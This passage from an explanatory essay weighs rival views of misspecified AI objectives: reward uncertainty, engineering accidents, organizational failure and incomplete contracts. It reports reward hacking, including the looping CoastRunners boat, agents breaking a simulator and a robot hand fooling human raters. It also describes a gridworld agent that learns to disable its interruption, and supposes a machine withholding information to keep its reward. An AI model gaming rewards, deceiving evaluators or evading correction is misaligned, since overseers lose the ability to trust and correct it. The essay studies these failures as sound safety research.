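where $V^*$ is how much *true* reward a robot would earn in $\tilde{M}$ by optimizing $\tilde{r}$, and $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at the job. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to work back from $\tilde{r}$ to the likely values of $r^*$.

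For example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her test environment has dirt and grass but no lava, and her reward doesn't mention lava. If she wanted the robot on the grass, she probably wouldn't have written a reward that kept it off, so the robot can be fairly confident that she wants it to stay off. But a true reward that heavily penalized lava would have produced the same behavior in her tests as one that ignored it, so the robot can't tell from her reward whether she wants it to avoid lava.

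Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. They counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. In one version, the danger resembled reward hacking. Two sensors had always agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square.

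The robot that inferred the true reward avoided lava much better than one that followed the written reward literally. In the sensor test, it went to the target that both sensors recognized. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. The classifier had to assign lava to one of these, and it sometimes labeled lava as "target".

These results also required the robot to plan for the worst reward function it considered plausible. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so by the averaging argument a robot that maximizes expected reward will treat lava as harmless and drive across it whenever that is quicker. Hadfield-Menell made the same point on AXRP, saying that for all the robot knows, lava could be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. A robot that plans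 for the worst case treats each square of lava as worth −10 and goes around it.

The lava experiment supports uncertainty combined with pessimism, which differs from the case for deference in the off-switch game. In that game, the robot maximized expected reward and waited because a person could tell it something. Nobody could in the grid world, and the designers had to add caution as a separate rule. They also had to choose a baseline for judging what counts as bad. If the baseline is the starting position, a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. The baseline that worked best in their tests was typical behavior in training, which such a robot tries to approximate.

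Pessimism also makes the robot miss rewards, since it will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. The paper therefore predicts that follow-up questions to the designer will be the key to handling wrong objectives. Those questions would again give the robot the evidence that makes its uncertainty useful.

Asking questions helps only if the robot can represent the answer. In the grid world, the true reward had to be at least close to one of those the robot considered. According to the paper, probably none of the candidate rewards would have come close if the robot had described terrain only by its color values. Hadfield-Menell gave a more familiar example on AXRP, saying that Facebook's systems measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. If a system considers only rewards built from clicks and viewing time, it will not consider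 that people might care about regret, however uncertain it is about how to weigh those two measures.

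## The view that wrong objectives are engineering accidents

A company whose systems don't account for regret could rebuild them around uncertainty about what people want. It could also just start measuring regret, test the new version, and look for the next problem. Engineers fix most defects the second way, and Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that researchers could study bad objectives in the same practical way.

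They call such a defect an *accident*. As in other branches of engineering, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system deployed for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes a similar comparison in the introduction to its interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. People who build a bridge, it says, don't leave its safety to a few "bridge not falling down engineers", because staying up is central to the design.

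Most public discussion of AI accidents had concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought that accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that the scenarios often made the discussion speculative and imprecise. They still expected accidents to matter more as systems gained autonomy, because a program that runs an industrial process, unlike one that only makes recommendations, may do damage before a person can catch its mistakes.

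### Three sources of accidents

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, which gives three sources and five research problems.

| Source of the accident | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer wrote the wrong objective | Side effects | Break a vase that is in its way |
| The designer wrote the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Cover messes so that it can't see them |
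| The designer can judge results correctly, but only at great expense | Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone along with the candy wrappers |
| The objective is right, but the system learns from poor data or with too simple a model | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop into an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right, but the system learns from poor data or with too simple a model | Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, never having seen a pet before |

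Only side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. In the phone example, the designers could find the right answer by asking whether anyone had lost one, but they can't ask about every object on every floor. In the mop example, making the robot uncertain about human preferences would not teach it about electricity.

Each problem comes with experiments that researchers could run on the systems of the day. To study side effects, they could give an agent the same simple goal in every trial but put a different set of vases in its path, so that it can't succeed by memorizing where they are. For oversight, they could show an agent its reward in only 10 percent of trials and see whether it learns almost as fast. For distributional shift, they could train a speech recognizer on a standard set of recordings, test it on noisy or accented speech, and check whether its confidence falls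 along with its accuracy.

Amodei and colleagues reject the view that bad objectives merely show the incompetence of individual designers. They trace reward hacking to several general causes besides Goodhart's law. A robot can check the state of an office only through imperfect sensors. Complicated systems have more bugs to exploit. Abstract goals require learned components, which carefully chosen inputs can fool. Feedback can distort a measure, as when a program shows popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular. And the reward is always computed somewhere physical, such as a sensor or a chip, that an agent could tamper with.

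Amodei and colleagues end the paper by granting that ad hoc fixes had handled many safety problems, but they argue that increasingly autonomous systems call for a unified approach. They therefore disagree with Russell less than the word "accident" suggests. Russell thinks one general cause, the fixed objective, underlies the others, while they list several causes that might need different treatments.

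### Uncertainty as one tool among several

An obvious treatment for side effects is to penalize change. If $s_0$ is the state of the office when the robot starts, and $d$ measures how much two states differ, the robot could maximize

$$\sum_t \big[R_t - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ determines how heavily change counts. This protects the vase even if nobody thought of vases. Unfortunately, it also penalizes changes that other people make. If someone moves a chair, the robot gains by moving it back.

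A better baseline is the state the office would have reached if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The measure $d$ is also a problem, because a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer describes the room.

Designers could instead penalize influence, so that the robot avoids situations where it could easily do damage. Empowerment, a standard measure of influence, depends on how many distinct outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. By this measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for a single bit, since the agent can only press it or not. Penalizing empowerment could even encourage a robot to smash a vase, because that removes its option of smashing the vase later.

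The same list of remedies includes assistance games. Amodei and colleagues liked the idea but thought practical systems were a long way from modeling people well enough to avoid side effects in general. They also list reward uncertainty. People have already arranged the world roughly to their liking, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. A robot that was uncertain about its reward, and whose beliefs reflected this, would avoid large effects.

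This use of uncertainty is more modest than Russell's. By the averaging argument, a robot that can't learn more about an unfamiliar object acts as if knocking it over carried a fixed penalty. Uncertainty here is a way of choosing an impact penalty, and it gives the robot no reason to consult anyone.

Amodei and colleagues treat uncertainty about what the designer wants as something to try, not as a new foundation, so a designer who got good results from an impact penalty would not need it. Their ten suggested defenses against reward hacking include capping the reward, combining several rewards, isolating the agent from the machinery that computes its reward, and planting loopholes as trip wires that set off an alarm. None of the ten uses assistance games or such uncertainty.

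Engineers now use some of these defenses routinely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers trained a model to write software patches. They tested each patch in a separate environment, so that changes the model had made to its own environment didn't carry over. They also deleted later project history that might have revealed the solution. A second model then examined the patches that passed the tests, and any it judged to be hacks scored zero. This procedure doesn't require the model to be unsure what its developers want.

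Learning what people want can also be an ordinary engineering task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda, assumes that a system can learn its user's intentions accurately enough to avoid specification problems in practice, which leaves open how accurate the learning must be.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

DeepMind researchers distinguished wrong objectives from other failures in a testable way in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The paper presents small worlds in which an agent moves around a grid and observes a reward $R$. A second function, $R^*$, which the agent never observes, measures what the designers actually want. If $R$ and $R^*$ are identical, the problem is one of *robustness*, since the agent has the right objective and must achieve it under difficult conditions. If they differ, the problem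 is one of *specification*.

Two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, scored well on $R$ and badly on $R^*$ in the worlds that tested side effects, reward hacking and behavior without a supervisor. Leike and colleagues pointed out that an agent has an incentive to become more robust, because it loses reward when it isn't, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They thought this was a reason for safety research to give specification higher priority, a view fairly close to Russell's.

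In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third category, *assurance*, in the first post of a new DeepMind blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, defines specification as whether a system's behavior matches its designer's intentions, robustness as whether it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as whether human operators can easily analyze and understand it. Trip wires seem to belong under assurance, since they can reveal a bad objective but don't improve it.

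These categories are useful only if people check which one a failure belongs to. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophes, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an incomplete objective isn't necessarily unsafe. They write that an objective may be defective if at least one of the policies that score best on it is unacceptable. Even then, a trained system may not maximize the objective it was trained on. Investigators should therefore trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, rather than automatically blame the objective.

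One of the gridworlds shows why this matters for Russell's argument about off switches. The agent has to pass through a square that halts it half the time, unless it first takes a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward on average. A2C learned to press it, while Rainbow learned to ignore the interruptions. Both agents had the same faulty objective, so the difference came from how they learned. Rainbow's behavior also depended on a small change to the code that recorded its actions during an interruption.

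Tracing an accident to a root cause also has limits. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) instead look for properties of the whole system that make accidents likely.

### The boat that went in circles

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. They earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

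The boat harmed nobody, so its behavior wasn't quite an accident by the 2016 definition, although the AI Incident Database lists it as an unintentional system safety failure. The case is good for comparing the two views because everyone agrees about the facts.

An engineer would say that OpenAI's researchers wrongly assumed the score on this course would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising AI behavior, add that the environment also contributed. With a different layout of targets, or no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. They conclude that designers have to examine the reward and the environment together.

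Sienicki and Sienicki prove a small result that makes the false assumption more precise. Let $G_S(\pi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ and $G_H(\pi)$ its value to the people concerned, on the same scale. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for *any* policy. If $\pi_S$ has the best score and $\pi_H$ is truly best, then

$$G_H(\pi_H) \le G_S(\pi_H) + \varepsilon \le G_S(\pi_S) + \varepsilon \le G_H(\pi_S) + 2\varepsilon$$

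so optimizing the score loses at most $2\varepsilon$. A score that was always within 5 points of the truth could cost at most 10. For CoastRunners, the score may well have tracked racing closely in every ordinary race. But the guarantee requires it to do so in the lagoon as well, and the optimizer went looking for exactly the place where it didn't.

If the engineer's reading is right, correcting the score or the course should end the behavior. A gridworld version of the race by Leike and colleagues supports this prediction. A boat moves around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows. Each step costs 1 point, and entering an arrow square in the right direction earns 3. A lap earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$ points. Stepping on and off a single arrow square for eight steps also earns 4, so the agent gets no more reward for racing.

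If the score is instead +1 for every clockwise step and −1 for every counterclockwise step, a lap earns 8 and going back and forth earns 0. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that agents trained on a score of this kind behaved well, while agents trained on the original reward alone learned the trick. So somebody could write down an adequate objective, at least for this race.

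Russell's reading also starts from the fact that the agent did what its objective rewarded. The agent had no information that anyone wanted it to finish, and no reason to look for any. If Russell is right, the next handwritten score for a sufficiently rich game will also have a loophole like the lagoon, and better agents will be more likely to find it. His fix is to build an agent that treats the score as evidence of what its designers want.

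The inverse reward design of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is hard to apply here because it treats a written reward as reliable in the environment where the designer developed it. OpenAI used the score on the same course that contained the lagoon, so the method, taken literally, would count the high-scoring loop as evidence that OpenAI wanted loops. It would work better if the agent could take into account that its designers had pictured only ordinary racing. Otherwise, the agent needs some other evidence from people.

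Clark and Amodei recommend getting such evidence, and here the two readings come closest to agreeing. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or people could rate its attempts. Clark and Amodei think a very small amount of feedback might have prevented the circling. They also suggest learning a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warn that an agent might learn from racing games that driving off the road hardly matters, then apply this where the stakes are higher.

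*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes keeping the faulty score but holding the agent close to some reference behavior. If the reference were ordinary human racing, this would discourage the agent's behavior in the lagoon, but it might also discourage a faster route through the course that no human had tried.

The view that wrong objectives are engineering accidents would be harder to defend if fixing one exploit regularly led to another. Dharna and colleagues report one such case in the video game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. But in a Pokémon game, an agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar screens stayed in the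 first town watching animated flowers and water until its programmer raised the threshold for what counted as unfamiliar. It then went off to explore. Two anecdotes aren't enough to establish which outcome is more common, or whether patching will still work as agents become more capable.

Agents that learn from people have gone wrong in the same ways, which is a problem for Russell's reading. In one experiment, people compared video clips of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and the robot learned a reward from their choices. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Russell could reply that the robot treated human judgments as the goal, when they were only evidence about whether it had grasped anything. That seems right, but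 a robot needs a good model of how people misjudge what they see to use this distinction.

A recent rerun of the gridworld race complicates both readings, because the failure came from the reward and the learning together. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the race to language models as text, without explaining the goal. They trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the faulty reward, and all of them ended up stepping back and forth on one arrow square. Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models found the trick at once and never tried a lap. But a lap would have earned no more reward, so better exploration alone would have given the models no reason to switch.

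One much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the race, scoring 48 out of about 50 on the hidden measure. Çağatan and Zhao think capable models can infer the task from the layout of the grid. A related model without the same reasoning training scored −9, and telling it to complete laps raised its score only to 22. Çağatan and Zhao did not train Qwen3-235B-Thinking on the faulty reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have kept completing laps when going back and forth earned just as much reward.

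## The view that failures come from organizations and requirements

When a company puts a machine on a public road, someone sets its requirements, other people may get hurt, and usually someone is responsible for stepping in when it goes wrong. The boat race had none of these roles. Some researchers think that how organizations handle these roles explains real failures better than the machine's objective does.

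In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the 2016 classification of accidents with what had happened to real systems. For each of three problems in the classification (safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight), they found cases that seemed to fit and looked for what the classification left out.

### Two car crashes

Their first case looks like a problem of safe exploration, because Uber was testing a self-driving car on public roads to collect data. On the evening of March 18, 2018, the car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash.

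According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. By the end of the delay, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and in that situation the system was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gradually. The system reported no faults during the trip.

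Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down about six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

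Raji and Dobbe overstate the NTSB's finding when they write that it declared the safety culture to be the official cause, but the investigation still gives their argument a lot of support. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators per car from two to one. Its supervisors could watch video of the operators but rarely did, and it had no dedicated safety manager. It had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking to switch off during tests. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

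An engineer could also cite this crash as a software failure, however. Uber later changed the software to remember where an object had been and to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash, so better software would probably have been enough that evening. But software under development will have other undiscovered faults, and an attentive operator can catch some of those too. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

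In the Tesla case, too, a person was meant to intervene. On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla going 74 mph hit the side of a truck turning across the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's set of driver-assistance features, which included cruise control and lane keeping. EHS Today (2017), a workplace safety magazine, reported that his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used Autopilot.

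The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods.

Raji and Dobbe point out that the Tesla driver could have overridden the system at any time. An off switch is not enough. In the off-switch game, the human considers the robot's proposal and decides well. But if the office robot proposes throwing out the papers and goes ahead unless she objects, and she is watching television, the proposal is worth 2.5, the same as acting without asking.

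### A hospital and a film service

Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed with IBM's Watson. The hospital invested $62 million over five years. Because privacy law restricted access to patient records, Watson drew on medical guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe write that its advice was often too general to help, and that by the end of the project no physician had trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

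Raji and Dobbe also describe a cancer drug from 2018 that regulators approved on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. This shows a real weakness, but it can't explain why the project ended, since their references include a 2017 article about the hospital's break with IBM. Judging by its title, the audit they cite is a review of procurement procedures, so it is better suited to showing how the hospital bought Watson than how good Watson's advice was.

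The case does show what can go wrong before anyone writes an objective, since somebody had to decide that a system without patient records was worth buying for this job. Raji and Dobbe contrast the system with IBM's genomics product, which used structured, consistently recorded data and was, they say, the most successful Watson launch. Choosing a more suitable task may have helped more than writing a better objective for the original one.

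Raji and Dobbe use Netflix as an example of side effects. The company released customer data for a contest to improve its recommendations. Customers sued over the exposure of their private records, and Netflix canceled its plans for another contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that it would have done so without a law protecting video records. They think people who control a system sometimes knowingly cause harm because it falls on someone else.

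Some harms also occur before the system does anything. Companies collect millions of images of faces to train facial recognition, and they pay workers badly to label disturbing material. An impact penalty can't prevent these harms, because it applies only to what the finished system does.

### Software that does what it should not

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, found a similar pattern in older technology. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she studied five losses and near-losses of spacecraft and rockets. She concluded that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and elsewhere, involve flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. The software does what its designers intended, but that behavior is unsafe.

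The likely explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a good example. Its software was supposed to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground, but the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software apparently treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

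This resembles the cleaning robot whose objective leaves out vases. But here the missing information was something people on the project already knew, not a subtle preference that nobody could put into words. It didn't reach the people who needed it, and making the software uncertain about human preferences would have been a roundabout way to fix that.

Some of Leveson's cases fit her generalization less well than others. A military satellite ended up in the wrong orbit because an engineer had entered an incorrect constant. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after software produced data in English units, although its developers said the specification required metric units. Both were errors in carrying out the requirements. Leveson attributes them to organizational problems. In the satellite case, for instance, she says that nobody was responsible for the whole software process and that no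 one took the engineers' warnings seriously enough.

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* builds these observations into a general theory called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. Legislators, regulators, managers, operators and automatic controllers each impose constraints on the level below, and they need feedback on whether those constraints are working. An accident happens when a necessary constraint is missing or nobody enforces it adequately.

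She illustrates the need for such a theory with a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a warning about low oil in a gearbox. It sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although every component had worked as specified.

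Applying Leveson's model to the NTSB's findings about the Uber crash gives something like this:

| Level | Constraint needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Make companies plan for inattentive operators | The state required no application for tests with a person in the car |
| Uber's managers | Keep enough safeguards while the software is unreliable | They removed the second operator and had no formal safety plan |
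| Supervisors | Make sure that operators watch the road | They rarely checked the videos |
| Operator | Watch the road and brake in an emergency | She was looking down |
| Software | Avoid people in the road | It misclassified the pedestrian and delayed braking |

Leveson thinks that looking for a single root cause is a mistake, because investigators can always go further back and often stop when they find someone to blame. That seems right, but if every level contributed, a company with a limited budget can't tell from her model alone which level to fix first.

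### Knowing about the risk

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the word "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when developers knew about the risk and didn't take it seriously enough. He also objects to "misuse" because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. Many people are instead willing to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

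Several commenters replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents but still blame on Boeing. He thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", was more likely to excuse everyone, since it suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

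The dispute is partly about connotations, but it also affects how well the 2016 definition works, because Amodei and colleagues required the results to be harmful *and unexpected*. Uber didn't expect that particular crash, but it employed operators because it expected its software to make mistakes. Tesla's case is clearer, because it is hard to call the same kind of failure unexpected the second time. After the Williston crash, the NTSB's chairman said publicly, as Good Morning America reported, that Tesla had let the driver use Autopilot outside the conditions it was designed for. In 2019 another Tesla drove under a truck crossing a road in Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to those conditions.

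Krueger's point about incentives draws on *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which argues that talk of accidents and misuse focuses on the last step before the harm. People then try to make an engineer more careful or a criminal less dangerous. But sometimes changing one person's behavior would barely change the risk, because someone else in the same position would do the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

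They also use Uber as an example, writing that its engineers turned off emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was considering cutting the project. The NTSB's later report gives other reasons. Volvo and Uber told investigators that their radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Both accounts could be partly true. Uber solved the radar problem after the crash by changing a frequency, but this doesn't prove that competition was why it hadn't done so earlier.

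Competition matters even more where no regulator can restrain everyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. A country in that position might fully understand the risk of accidents and still take it.

### Whose objective

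Defenders of the other two views can reply that even a well-run organization has to give its machines some objective. Suppose Uber had employed an excellent safety manager and two attentive operators. Someone would still have had to decide when the car should brake for an object that might be a person. If $p$ is the probability that it is one, $C_F$ the cost of braking for nothing and $C_M$ the cost of failing to brake for a person, the car should brake when

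$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If failing to brake is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability that braking is needed exceeds 1 percent. If it is 9,999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01 percent. Even a well-managed organization has to choose this ratio, though management affects who chooses it and whether anyone checks it.

Russell can also reply that supervisors and regulators can correct a capable machine only if it does not resist. None of Raji and Dobbe's cases involves a machine that resisted correction, so they are weak evidence about machines that might, though better evidence about what goes wrong with the machines companies have deployed.

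The complaint that Russell's approach considers only one person is easier to answer. Assistance games began with one human and one robot, but the mathematics allows for more. If person $i$ wants $\theta_i$, the machine could maximize

$$\sum_i w_i\, R_i(s,a;\theta_i)$$

where $w_i$ is how much that person's preferences count. The machine can be uncertain about every $\theta_i$ and learn about each from that person's behavior. A car built this way would have a reason to care about pedestrians as well as passengers.

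But someone still has to choose how much weight each person's preferences get. Suppose a shortcut through a residential street is worth 4 to a car's passengers and −3 to the residents. With equal weights, the total is +1 and the car takes the shortcut. If the residents count double, the total is −2 and it stays on the main road. Even complete information about what everyone wants would not settle which route the car should take. Asking people to set the weights doesn't solve this, because the passengers and residents may disagree about those too, and the machine would need a rule for combining their answers.

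Russell leans toward giving everyone's preferences equal weight. That is a defensible moral position, but the machine can't learn it only by observing what people want, and a company whose passengers pay for the ride has an incentive to choose different weights. The company also decides whose behavior the machine observes. A ride service collects much more evidence about its customers than about the people who live along its routes. Even with equal weights, the machine's estimates of preferences would be less certain for the residents, who never agreed to the service and may have no way to correct it.

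## Whether objectives can be written completely or repaired in time

After a company decides how much the residents of a street count, someone still has to write the car's objective. Russell expects that objective to have important gaps. Engineers may expect gaps too, but they plan to find and close them. They therefore disagree partly about whether people can write complete objectives and partly about whether people can correct incomplete ones before serious harm occurs.

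Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would set the worker's reward for every action in every situation, but real contracts rarely do. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" looks complete, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

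Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield grant that a bad reward looks like an error in design, and that sometimes it is one, just as lawyers sometimes draft badly. But they conclude that "reward misspecification is not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." They think most of the reasons for gaps in contracts carry over to rewards:

| Why contracts have gaps | What happens with rewards |
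|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The designer never pictures a vase in the robot's path |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | The designer decides not to spend more time on rare cases |
| A court couldn't observe or verify what matters | No known technique can make a machine learn the reward the designer wants |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The designer expects to revise the reward later |
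| The parties expect a court to fill the gaps | The designer leaves some decisions to a third party who will know more |

People also leave gaps in contracts for strategic reasons. Someone who knows about an unlikely problem may not ask for a clause about it, because asking would reveal the problem. Machines and designers don't bargain like this today, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an advanced machine that expected people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the current one.

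These reasons support Russell to different degrees. Designers can't overcome the limits of their imagination by trying harder, but they could spend more on rare cases if the stakes justified it. A designer who expects to revise the reward is already following the engineers' plan. So the comparison with contracts is a good reason to think complete objectives can't be written, but it doesn't show that incomplete objectives are dangerous, since people rely on incomplete contracts every day.

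### Why incomplete contracts still work

Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and pays her by the box. The contract doesn't mention vases, and there are none in the room when she starts. If a vase later appears in her path, she will walk around it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the contract's *implied terms*. The worker knows that if she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other people may hear about it, and she will probably feel ashamed. Both sides know when they agree to the contract that courts and social norms will fill its gaps. The same norms protect the worker, since nobody would expect her to finish the job if the employer locked her out.

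A general rule such as "never break anything" would not be an adequate substitute. Nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain supplies for trauma patients, but the patients may care a great deal if they consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the machine would need to predict whether people would judge an action wrong in its context, and to count that judgment against the action. They consider programming a community's norms into a machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Predicting these judgments differs from learning one person's preferences, as a robot does in the basic assistance game, because norms belong to a group.

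Fines and dismissal do little to deter a machine, so the predicted judgment alone would have to restrain it the way courts, employers and guilt restrain people. That makes the predicted judgment another proxy. If the machine learned from actual complaints, it might learn that breaking a vase is acceptable when nobody will find out. Designers would have to train it to predict what people would think if they knew everything, and they have much less data about that.

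### Paying for what is easy to measure

Employers often get objectives wrong even with courts and norms to help them. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a well-known 1975 management article, Kerr (1995) observes that people find out which activities earn rewards and then do those, or pretend to, often neglecting almost everything else. A university that hopes for good teaching but promotes professors for their publications can expect them to put publishing ahead of teaching.

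One solution is to reward B as well, but that requires measuring B, which is sometimes impossible. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proved in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that it can then be best not to reward A either.

One of their examples is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care the contractor takes. Let $t_1$ be the attention the contractor gives to care and $t_2$ the attention given to speed. If the homeowner offers a bonus at rate $\alpha$ for timeliness, a contractor who doesn't mind risk chooses $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximize

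$$\alpha\,\mu(t_2) - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where $\mu$ is how timely the work turns out to be and $C$ is the personal cost of the effort. The contractor enjoys working up to a point, and cares only about the total effort, not how it is divided. With no bonus, the contractor will therefore do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the homeowner asks. With any bonus at all, moving an hour from care to speed raises the contractor's pay at no cost, so $t_1$ drops to zero. If careless work is worthless to the homeowner, even a tiny bonus ruins the job.

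Real contractors are less extreme, but a weaker version of the result holds more generally. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why critics of tying teachers' pay to test scores might prefer a fixed salary.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly but cannot reliably reward it for cooperating with other drivers, so they may need to weaken the reward for speed.

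However, a fixed wage works because people do some good work without a bonus. If a reinforcement learning agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal, so the reward doesn't favor driving well over driving badly or not driving at all. Designers can weaken a reward that distorts behavior, but they then need something else to produce good behavior, as pride in the work does for a contractor.

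### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how often experts get rewards wrong. They gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The participants wrote a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

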